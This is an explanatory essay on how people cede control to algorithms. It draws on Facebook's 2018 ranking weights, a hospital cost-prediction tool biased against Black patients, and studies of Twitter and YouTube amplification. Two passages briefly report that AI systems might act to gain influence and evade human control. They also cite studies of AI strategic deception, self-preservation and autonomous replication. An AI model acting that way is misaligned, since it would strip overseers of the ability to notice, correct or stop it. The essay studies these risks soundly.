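# How People Have Ceded Control to Algorithms: Recommender Systems, Clinical Tools and Automated Decisions

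## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm

People hand a decision to an algorithm when they let a computer system make it, or let the system's output settle it in practice, where a person used to decide or would otherwise have to. Social media companies use algorithms to choose what each user reads, hospitals to identify patients who may be falling ill, benefit offices to work out who owes money, and sellers to set prices. This is called delegation, and much of it works well. Researchers began to study it and governments began to worry about it because some of these systems went wrong for years before anyone stopped them, and because some researchers suspect that enough delegation could leave people unable to take back control of their decisions.

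The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, is an early official statement of the worry. It carries a notice that it does not represent government policy, and the experts who reviewed it only supplied comments. The paper says that organisations around the world are already deploying "misaligned" AI systems (systems whose behaviour departs from what people intend) and causing harm in unexpected ways. It gives three examples: recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content, medical algorithms that misdiagnosed American patients, and medical algorithms that recommended the wrong prescriptions. Each example has a single footnote, one citing an academic study and the other two citing magazine articles.

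The examples are weak support for a claim about the whole world, and they fall outside the paper's own subject. "Frontier AI" meant highly capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but the examples all concern narrower software. Using them was reasonable because by 2023 narrow systems, unlike general-purpose models, had been in use long enough to leave a record.

According to the UK government, people keep delegating to systems with such faults because the systems often do as well as people or better, or cost less, and because competition pushes organisations to use them. Misplaced trust also contributes. The government cited a Deloitte survey in which 43% of generative AI users wrongly believed that the technology's output was always factually correct. It described two ways in which people might lose control. They may hand over more and more important decisions until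 taking them back becomes difficult, or AI systems may themselves act to gain influence and reduce human control, which would be easier if people had already handed over a good deal. The government also noted that many experts thought such outcomes very unlikely, and that some considered the discussion a distraction from present harms.

### Four kinds of system

The word "algorithm" covers several different things. The simplest is a fixed rule that a programmer or official writes out in full, such as "sound the alarm if the patient's pulse passes 130." Anyone who can read the rule can predict its result in a new case and object to it.

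Developers make statistical predictions by fitting a formula to the records of many earlier patients. The formula turns a new patient's age, pulse and blood results into a probability of, for example, deterioration within a day. Even if the formula predicts badly, reading it may not reveal a specific mistake, so someone has to judge it by comparing its predictions with what later happened to the patients.

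A recommender system uses many such predictions at once to select and order items such as posts, videos or products for each user. It typically estimates how likely the user is to click on each item or keep watching. Each choice is trivial, and two users seldom see the same list, so an outsider has no single decision to examine. Faults appear mainly as patterns across many choices and users, and the company holds most of the data needed to find them.

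A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of documents, then train it further on selected material so that its answers suit its users. As the UK government noted, these models regularly give plausible but incorrect answers in a confident tone, so readers see few outward signs of error. With extra software, a model can browse the web or send emails in pursuit of a goal, and is then called an agent. The agents of 2023 got stuck on most tasks. Little more than two years later, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a framework for handing agents complex work, including work that one agent passes to another.

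### From a warning to an action

Any of these systems can have a small role or a large one. For example, a hospital might use software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In the smallest role, the software only informs. It displays a risk score beside the patient's name, and a nurse decides what, if anything, to do. In a larger role, it recommends an order for blood tests and antibiotics, which has no effect until a doctor approves it. The hospital could go further and have the software act unless stopped, placing the order itself and giving the doctor ten minutes to cancel. Finally, the hospital could connect the software to an infusion pump and let it act alone, with or without a note in the record afterwards.

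Engineers have a finer scale, which Sheridan and Verplank set out in 1978. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no assistance to one that acts while ignoring the human. The version in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) includes a level at which the human has "a restricted time to veto". This level changes the arrangement most, because the computer's decision goes ahead if the human does nothing. A patient whose busy doctor overlooks a recommendation for antibiotics doesn't get them, but if the doctor overlooks an order that goes ahead by default, the patient gets them whether or not they are needed.

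Either can be the better design. Older ground-proximity systems in aircraft only warned pilots that they were flying into the ground. Newer ones take control if the pilot does not, and few pilots would want the software to wait for approval seconds before a crash. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) justifies the change by weighing how well people perform, how reliable the automation is and how serious a mistake would be.

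Even software that is meant only to inform people can end up making decisions for them. If nurses stop checking on patients whom the software has not flagged, their reliance on it determines which patients get no attention. A system's label is therefore a poor guide to how much people have delegated to it. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, classes spam filters, automated lending decisions and fraud detectors as systems with a human "on the loop" only if someone can override the decision afterwards. Otherwise, it classes the same software as "out of the loop".

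A more basic complaint about the ten levels is that they form a single scale, on which more automation always means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that designers can aim for a great deal of both. Whether they can depends on what counts as control.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal or official authority to overrule or stop a system. Effective control is the practical ability to notice that the system is wrong, correct it, and stop it. Writers on AI ethics use a related phrase, "meaningful human control", and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explains that "meaningful" stresses that the control has to be effective. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify,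 or shut down a model". That wording covers correcting and stopping but omits noticing, which has to come first because people are unlikely to stop a system that seems to be working.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that most writing on loss of control never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They borrow a loop from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, that runs from sensing to decision-making to intervention and back to sensing. Sensing corresponds to the ability to notice, and intervention corresponds to the abilities to correct and stop.

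Their account makes the three abilities more precise in two places. First, whoever is in control must be able to change what the system is for. A hospital that can adjust the threshold of its sepsis alarm, but cannot get the vendor to change what the alarm predicts, has only some of the control it needs. Second, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, they require that the means of control match the disturbances to be dealt with. An office that handles one complaint well may be unable to handle a thousand at once. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation, which is close to the distinction between formal and effective control. A boiler may be powerful enough to heat a house through a blizzard, but the house will still go cold if the owner has capped the output to save fuel.

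A thermostat acts all day without anyone's approval, which puts it near the top of the engineers' scale of automation. Yet the householder is still in control. She sets the temperature, feels it when the room is cold, and can turn the dial or switch the heating off. The device, as Chin and colleagues point out, sets no goals of its own. High automation and high human control can therefore go together, at least where errors are easy to feel and slow to do damage.

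An autopilot is a harder case. The pilot has the authority to disengage it and can do so in a moment, but may not notice the need to, because a pilot learns much of what the aircraft is doing from instruments. Chin and colleagues give Air France Flight 447 as an example of failed sensing. Ice crystals temporarily obstructed the airspeed sensors and made the speed readings unreliable, and the sequence ended in a complete loss of control of the aircraft, even though no one had taken any authority away from the crew.

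A manager who has to approve every loan refusal that a piece of software proposes may sign them all. On the engineers' scale this is a modest arrangement, well below the thermostat, because no refusal takes effect without her signature. But if she does not read the files, she will not notice a wrong refusal or use her power to stop it. Organisation theorists speak of a "zone of indifference", which Tomašev and colleagues describe as the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. A manager who signs without reading is acting as the software's subordinate, whatever her title. Her signatures alone do not prove this, since a careful manager with excellent software might also approve everything. To tell the two apart, someone would have to include wrong proposals among the files and count how many she catches.

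### Delegation, error and transfers of power

People cede control when they delegate a decision and give up effective control over it. People often delegate without giving up that control. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that leaves the driving and unloading to its drivers. The company does not control how a driver takes a bend, but it controls its deliveries as long as it sets the routes, learns when parcels are late and can send another truck. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock where he wants it without directing each sheep. Any description of control therefore needs to include who has it and at what level.

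Tomašev and colleagues say that sound delegation to an AI agent includes an explicit transfer of authority and responsibility, clear boundaries and continuing checks on performance. They want stricter terms where results are hard to verify or impossible to undo. For the sepsis alarm, this favours caution about the infusion pump, because a doctor can disregard a risk score but can't undo a dose.

Losing control of an algorithm is different from the algorithm making errors. If staff catch a faulty system and repair it within a week, it may have done harm, but nobody lost control of it. People can also lose control of a system that works properly and suffer no harm until conditions change. Chin and colleagues likewise hold that losing control does not automatically bring bad consequences. The UK government's medical examples may therefore not show a loss of control by themselves. A wrong diagnosis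 shows that an algorithm erred, but to show that doctors had ceded control, we would also need to know whether they could tell it was wrong, whether they could overrule it, and how long the algorithm stayed in use after the errors came to light.

Sometimes control passes from one group of people to another. Ride-hailing firms use software to allocate jobs, set performance measures and enforce rules of behaviour, and Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing literature that links such management to stress, health risks and worse jobs. A driver managed this way has lost control over much of her working day, and the firm has gained it, provided it can still adjust the software as it likes. Her complaint is mainly against the firm, and a more controllable algorithm would not resolve it if the firm were still in control.

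Definitions that take one party's standpoint miss such cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which leaves out the driver's situation. One party can also lose control without another gaining it. In an example from Chin and colleagues, AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court, and the judges lose some control over proceedings but no machine acquires it.

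### Gradual and active loss of control

The UK government's two routes can now be defined more precisely. Loss of control is gradual when delegated decisions accumulate until people can no longer notice, correct or stop what the systems do, and active when an AI system itself acts to escape or reduce human control. Official documents often call the gradual form "passive". In a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library attributed it to decisions too opaque, complex or fast for people to supervise, excessive trust in automated decisions, and competition that rewards organisations for automating more than they can oversee.

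Evidence about active loss of control does not carry over to passive loss of control, or vice versa. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged active loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Their review did not cover passive loss of control. The deception experiments, whether a reader finds them artificial or alarming, therefore do not show whether people are gradually ceding control to sepsis alarms or to automated systems in benefit offices.

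Either form can also be defined very strictly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and says the systems current in February 2026 lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a fuller wording, in which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". By that measure, an agency that can withdraw a faulty benefits program next month has not lost control, however much damage the program has done. But regaining control can become gradually harder, even while a system is performing well. For example, if a hospital lets experienced night nurses go because its alarm is reliable, the alarm becomes harder to switch off.

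## Proxy targets: systems that optimise a stand-in for what people want

A proxy target is a measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of what people want. Designers have to choose what a system will predict, and they often use a proxy because what people want from a decision is seldom on record. A hospital wants to give extra help to the patients who need it most, but its files don't record need, so designers might have the system predict medical bills instead. A social media company may want users to feel, a year from now, that the app was good for them, but it can't wait a year to decide which post to show next, so its system might maximise clicks.

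In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why social media companies optimise for engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. A company's broad goals, such as advertising revenue or contented users, give no guidance about a single post at a given moment. Engagement can be measured for every post, and the data are plentiful. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos.

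A proxy is useful because it usually moves with the real aim, as when people tend to click on what interests them. Problems arise when a system optimises hard for the proxy. Suppose that each post has some real worth to a reader, V, and that its measured score is V + E, where E stands for everything else that raises the score, such as a misleading headline. E averages out to zero in a random sample of posts, but not among the highest scorers, because a post can reach the top through a large V or a large E. If the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, E accounts for half of the top posts' lead over the average, so readers still gain from the ranking, but only half as much as the scores suggest.

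They may stop gaining once the people who make posts learn what raises E and deliberately produce it. Until 2012, according to Narayanan, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous. YouTube then switched to expected viewing time, which a thumbnail alone cannot supply. A measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

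### Ranking a feed

A large platform builds a feed in four steps. Software first gathers candidates, cutting the available posts to a few hundred. A statistical model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Finally it sorts the posts by score, with adjustments such as spreading out posts by the same author. In Narayanan's reconstruction of Facebook's formula from 2018, the score of one post for one user is roughly

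score = a × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

where each p is the probability of one kind of action, each w is the weight of that action, and a reflects how close the user is to whoever posted. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. People at the company set the weights by hand, so the weights are where the company states what it is after.

### Facebook's 2018 change

Likes, comments and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour exchanges between friends and family over passive viewing of videos and articles. He said this would be better for users and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former product manager, show another motive, which was staff's fear that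 people might eventually stop using Facebook (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, *Wall Street Journal*).

The company named its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to settle the weights, according to Metz's CNN report on the same documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving extra likes and comments, so the weights partly reflected what would keep people posting. Many respondents said they put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added received the top weight.

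In the scale for early 2018, a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. (The two news reports disagree about replies to event invitations.) A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words, regardless of their meaning, so a six-word insult could count as significant. The company multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

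Facebook used these points to measure how well the feed was doing, and Narayanan's reconstruction also uses them as weights in the ranking score. The example below follows his reconstruction, with invented probabilities. Both posts come from friends, so they count in full.

| Predicted action | Weight | Photo of a new dog | Post calling cyclists a menace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% → 0.40 | 5% → 0.05 |
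| Reaction emoji | 5 | 6% → 0.30 | 5% → 0.25 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% → 0.30 | 6% → 1.80 |
| Score | | 1.00 | 2.10 |

The friend's dog photo is eight times as likely to get a like, but the post about cyclists outscores it by more than two to one. If the post comes from a fellow group member, its score halves to 1.05, still just above the photo's. If it comes from a stranger, its score falls to 0.63, below the photo's. The multipliers therefore gave some protection, but not against quarrels among people who knew each other.

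The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz found that it slowed the fall in comments and, in tests that August, mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

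In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading best. He cited a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles about animals had trouble spreading. Peretti had his own reasons to object, because BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found in November that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

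Political parties also adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of it, and parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and blaming Facebook gives them an excuse for a nasty campaign, but the accounts are still useful evidence because the parties were admitting that they deliberately changed what they published.

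Facebook's data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting posts that had spread beyond the original author's friends and followers. A year later, Facebook reduced a boost for posts likely to collect comments and shares further down a chain of resharing, but only for civic and health topics and in a few countries. Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing a wider change, wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

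In September 2020, Metz reports, Facebook staff announced that they would reduce the weight of the angry reaction, which they had already cut to 1.5 points, to zero. The company also lowered the weight of reshares to 1.5 that year but kept the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that this helped posts designed to start arguments, though the leaked documents are inconclusive. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

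Facebook disputed much of the criticism. Spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson told CNN that the company had already counted likes, comments and shares before 2018, and had tested several versions of the metric before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. None of these statements contradicts the staff memos, which were about what the ranking rewarded on Facebook, not where political division came from.

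### How ranking and behaviour feed each other

A ranking changes what people do, which then affects the next ranking. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this feedback loop in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Each reader sees a ranked list of ten news articles about the same event, clicks on one, and may then like or share it. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, or 1 + η if the reader also likes or shares it, where η is the reward for active engagement. Popular articles move up the list for the next reader. Another setting, λ, controls personalisation by multiplying the weight of clicks from people in a different political group by 1 − λ. At λ = 1, the left, the centre and the right each have a separate list.

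To see how people use such lists, the researchers first showed articles in random order to 432 Americans in 2025. Readers clicked on an article about 1.09 times as often as on the one just below it, other things being equal. They preferred articles from their own side. Roughly half of those with extreme views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. Together, these habits are enough to drive the loop. Readers with extreme views like and share more, so the articles they choose move up the list, and less extreme readers on the same side then see those articles first.

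Another 1,534 participants used lists that changed as people clicked. Some had a common list ranked by clicks alone (λ = 0, η = 0), and others had separate lists with a large reward for likes and shares (λ = 1, η = 100). With the separate lists, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and about 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly.

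The reward in this experiment was very large, with one like or share counting as much as a hundred extra clicks. The experiment also changed personalisation and reward together. Only the simulations separated them, and there personalisation had the stronger effect. The experiment convincingly shows that the loop can run with real people, but the 20% figure can't be applied to Facebook. The researchers also didn't measure opinions, which are distinct from clicks.

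The evidence for the effect of position is stronger. A factor of 1.09 per place compounds over five places to a loss of about a third of the clicks. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, found an effect of similar size by another method. They showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular page, rotating the same ten posts so that each appeared at different heights. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being chosen by about 40%. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason, and they did not rate higher-placed posts as more relevant, trustworthy or well made. A company that treats clicks as preferences is therefore partly measuring the effect of its own earlier ordering. Engineers know this and try to correct for it, but it is hard for users to notice.

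George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues ran a six-week experiment in the summer of 2022, which one of them described in the University of Chicago publication ProMarket. The 742 participants used Facebook, X and YouTube with a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, hid posts and comments that at least two in ten people would probably find rude or hostile. That group spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and clicked on fewer advertisements. Across the three platforms, an overall index of engagement fell by a small amount, 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other sites such as Reddit. The participants' own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

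That last result shows one part of the loop outside the laboratory, with exposure affecting what people write. The study did not find another part, in which the feed adapts to its users. The platforms selected as much toxic material for these users as before, even though the users went six weeks without seeing it.

The same researchers asked 4,120 people how much they would want to be paid to read more posts like those they had just seen. More toxic posts made people 18% more likely to open the comments, but some of those posts left readers worse off by this measure. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* gives similar evidence from Twitter, whose users did not prefer the political tweets that its engagement-based algorithm selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted, which is also a proxy, reduced angry and partisan content but risked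 reinforcing echo chambers.

None of this makes a good case for abolishing ranking. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that a Facebook employee, asking in a 2018 presentation whether ranking was good, called the evidence for it "extensive, and nearly universal". People liked ranked feeds better than chronological ones, and use dropped at once when the company switched ranking off. The employee also thought that ranking encouraged shallow friendships, but colleagues disagreed. Use is itself a proxy for what people want, but their stated preference for ranked feeds is harder to dismiss.

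### Predicting cost in place of need

A proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit it. Many American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places on these programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually, they had data on the software's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients.

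The software used a year of insurance claims to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. The software did not use race, but it predicted how much a patient's care would cost.

Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same scores. Yet the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, including transport,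 jobs, distrust of medicine and doctors' treatment of Black patients. The software scored patients with low expected costs as healthier, even if their costs were low because they went without care, so a more accurate cost forecast would have reproduced the disparity more closely.

To measure the gap, the researchers repeatedly replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is the study's best known, but it is a benchmark based on how ill each patient turned out to be, which is information no software has in advance.

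They also trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Changing the target reduced accuracy only slightly. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost model and 12.1% under the illness model, and the models did about equally well on other outcomes. Unlike Facebook, the hospital already had a better target in its data.

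### Who gave up control

Facebook's users never had formal control over the ranking. They could leave or scroll past what they disliked, but they couldn't see the weights, and the Reddit experiment suggests that people don't notice how much position affects their choices. Publishers and political parties understood the system better but had little more freedom. Spanish parties told Facebook that they felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". They could still write whatever they liked, but they had lost some of their practical ability to be heard without attacking someone.

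Whether Facebook itself had lost control is more debatable. Narayanan thinks that engineers have very little control over what a ranking algorithm does to a platform, because they are steering a complicated system with a few weights. James Barnes, a former employee, told the *Journal* that the company hadn't understood how the change might backfire. These accounts fit 2018 reasonably well, but not 2020. By then, staff had identified a harmful part of the formula, tested a repair and put it into use for some topics. Zuckerberg could have extended the repair but set a condition instead. Facebook still had effective control over that part of the ranking and chose not to use it fully. But it had given up an independent standard, because the condition meant judging the repair by the same metric that was in doubt.

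The hospital's doctors had the authority to correct the score for patients referred to them, but their review left most of the disparity in place. They did not review patients below the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors were not solely responsible.

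The manufacturer had chosen the target, and the hospital had accepted it with the product. This was normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that ran the same check separately for Black and White patients would have found nothing wrong.

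## Amplification: what recommender systems change in what people see and think

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the hospital's software against how ill its patients turned out to be. A feed is harder to check, because its records show what a reader saw but not what she would have seen if the company had chosen posts in some other way. Researchers have to supply that other feed themselves, as a baseline. Amplification is the extra exposure that an item gets from an algorithm compared with the baseline:

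amplification = (exposure under the algorithm ÷ exposure under the baseline) − 1

If 12 of every 100 posts in a woman's feed come from political activists, and the baseline feed would have had 10, the algorithm amplified activists' posts by 20%. A negative figure means it showed her fewer than the baseline would have. The figure depends heavily on the baseline, as these invented numbers show for the same 12 posts.

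| Baseline | Activists' posts per 100 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Her own feed in chronological order | 10 | +20% |
| A new account that has never clicked on anything | 4 | +200% |
| The ranked feeds of people with mixed politics | 12 | 0% |
| A feed ordered by what she says she wants to see | 8 | +50% |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. Comparing her feed with a chronological one, which lists posts from the accounts she follows with the newest first, shows what would change if she turned the ranking off. The chronological feed isn't neutral either, because accounts that post constantly fill it. The comparison with a new account combines the algorithm's effect with the effect of her own behavior, since she may have spent the past month clicking on activists' posts. The comparison with her stated wishes shows how badly the feed serves her.

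Comparing a user's feed with other people's ranked feeds shows only how the platform treats users differently. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), for example, compared the timelines of left-leaning and right-leaning monitoring accounts on X (formerly Twitter) with those of politically balanced accounts during that year's American election. A politician who appears more often in the left-leaning timelines than in the balanced ones gets a positive score, but a politician X promoted equally to everyone would score zero.

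Amplification concerns only what people are shown. People scroll past much of their feeds, and they can read a post without changing their minds. Evidence that an algorithm shows people more of something is therefore not evidence that it leads them to consume more of it, and evidence of greater exposure or consumption is not evidence that their attitudes change.

### What Twitter showed its users

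When Twitter began ranking home timelines in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old chronological timeline, which provided a good baseline for measuring the effects of ranking. This group included nearly two million daily active accounts. The company's own audit, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), compared it with a random 4% of accounts that had ranked timelines.

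The researchers measured reach, the number of people who saw at least one tweet from a given group on a given day. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Suppose a party's tweets reached 1,000 people with chronological timelines and 8,000 with ranked ones. The study had four times as many people with ranked timelines, so proportional reach would have been 4,000. The actual reach was double that, so the amplification is 100%.

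The audit covered 3,634 accounts belonging to members of seven national legislatures, from April to August 2020. Ranking increased every party's reach, and some parties reached three times as many people as they would have without it. This was possible partly because ranked timelines also included tweets from accounts that a user did not follow. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained significantly more reach than the main left-wing party. In Germany, the difference was not significant. Ranking increased reach by 167% for Canada's Conservatives and 43% for its Liberals, and by 176% for Britain's Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties, contrary to what many critics of the platform expected.

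Yet when Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians, party made no significant difference. The two results are compatible because politicians in the same party share some of their audience. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking raises every politician's audience from 100 people to 150. On chronological timelines, the same 100 people see both of the first party's politicians, so that party reaches 100 people. The second party's politicians have separate audiences, so it reaches 200. If each party reaches 250 people on ranked timelines, the first has gained 150% and the second 25%, although all four politicians gained 50%. The audit therefore supports the claim that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing parties as a whole, but not that it favoured the typical right-wing politician.

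The differences for news were smaller. Articles from outlets that the ratings firm AllSides places on the left gained 12%. Partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and those on the right gained marginally more than those on the left. Under the ratings of a second firm, Ad Fontes, the partisan left gained clearly less than most other groups. Any finding about which side of the press an algorithm favours therefore depends on how outlets are classified.

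Even this experiment had no baseline free of the algorithm's influence, because people with chronological timelines still saw posts that others had found through ranking and shared. This probably narrowed the gap between the groups, so the researchers think their figures understate the true effect. Twitter also used the same comparison to improve its ranking, so the ranking kept changing during the experiment.

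The audit did not establish why the right gained more. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) suggests an answer for a later period. It reused data from Milli and colleagues' *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which recorded each of 806 Americans' ranked and chronological feeds at the same time in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. That study found more emotional tweets and more attacks on political opponents in the ranked feeds. Efstratiou and colleagues examined which accounts had gained visibility.

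Right-leaning accounts became more visible in the ranked feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether the account was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. The analysis is correlational, and Musk's ownership can't explain the pattern that Twitter's own staff found in 2020. But the analysis does suggest that a ranking system can favour one side without using anyone's politics as an input, if it promotes agitating posts and that side publishes more of them.

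Ranking also concentrated attention. In a politically balanced subset of 376 participants, Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. Six news organisations, including the *New York Times*, the Associated Press and Fox News, were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none were in the top ten in the ranked feeds. The ranked feeds contained about half as many different accounts. However, people on the same political side had less in common in their ranked feeds than in their chronological ones. This is the opposite of what the "filter bubble" theory predicts, that personalisation isolates people among views they already hold.

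### Extremist videos on YouTube

The UK government's discussion paper said that recommendation algorithms increase the *consumption* of extremist content, which is a stronger claim than saying they increase exposure to it. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (Whittaker, Looney and colleagues, 2021) is a useful test of this claim because the researchers compared YouTube, Reddit and the smaller network Gab, and let YouTube and Reddit adapt to each account's behaviour.

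In early 2019, researchers set up three automated YouTube accounts and subscribed each to the same ten far-right channels and ten apolitical ones. For a week the accounts only visited the home page, twice a day. Each then watched the same 20 videos to start the recommendations. At every visit after that, one account watched ten recommended videos, seven from the far-right channels and three from the apolitical ones. A second account reversed those proportions, and the third watched nothing more. The researchers labelled the recommended videos as moderate, fringe or extreme. A video was extreme if it justified or glorified violence, or described a group as less than human.

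The account that watched mostly far-right videos became twice as likely to be shown extreme ones and 1.39 times as likely to be shown fringe ones. YouTube also placed extreme videos higher on its page, at a median position of 5th out of 18, compared with 10th for moderate videos. The other two accounts became about three times less likely to be shown extreme videos. On Reddit, a similar experiment found no significant increase. On Gab, where technical failures limited the researchers to five sessions, none of the timelines prioritised extreme posts, although one favoured fringe posts over moderate ones.

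This is decent evidence that YouTube amplified extreme videos for an account already watching far-right ones, though it comes from one account per condition over two weeks. Only 85 of the 1,443 recommended videos were extreme, and the two labellers agreed on about three-quarters of a test sample from YouTube. The experiment gives no evidence about consumption, because the researchers' script fixed what the accounts watched. When YouTube offered too few far-right videos to fill the quota of seven, the account watched some of them twice. The experiment also didn't show YouTube leading anyone from sport and weather to extremism, since the account that preferred those subjects was shown less extreme material. The UK government would have been accurate if it had written that one large platform recommended more extremist videos to accounts that already watched similar ones.

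To show that recommendations change what people watch, researchers would need to know what people watched and what they would have watched without the recommendations. According to Whittaker and colleagues, a YouTube marketing director told a House of Commons committee that about 70% of viewing on the site came from recommendations. That makes a large effect possible, but people might have searched for many of the same videos anyway.

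Two earlier studies of YouTube, both from 2019, reached opposite conclusions. Ribeiro and colleagues examined two million recommendations and found that a viewer could get from contrarian commentators to the white-nationalist "alt-right" by following recommended channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev found that YouTube mostly directed people away from extreme channels and towards mainstream ones. As Whittaker and colleagues point out, both teams collected recommendations from YouTube's data service, which didn't personalise them, so neither tested what YouTube recommends to someone with a history of watching extreme videos.

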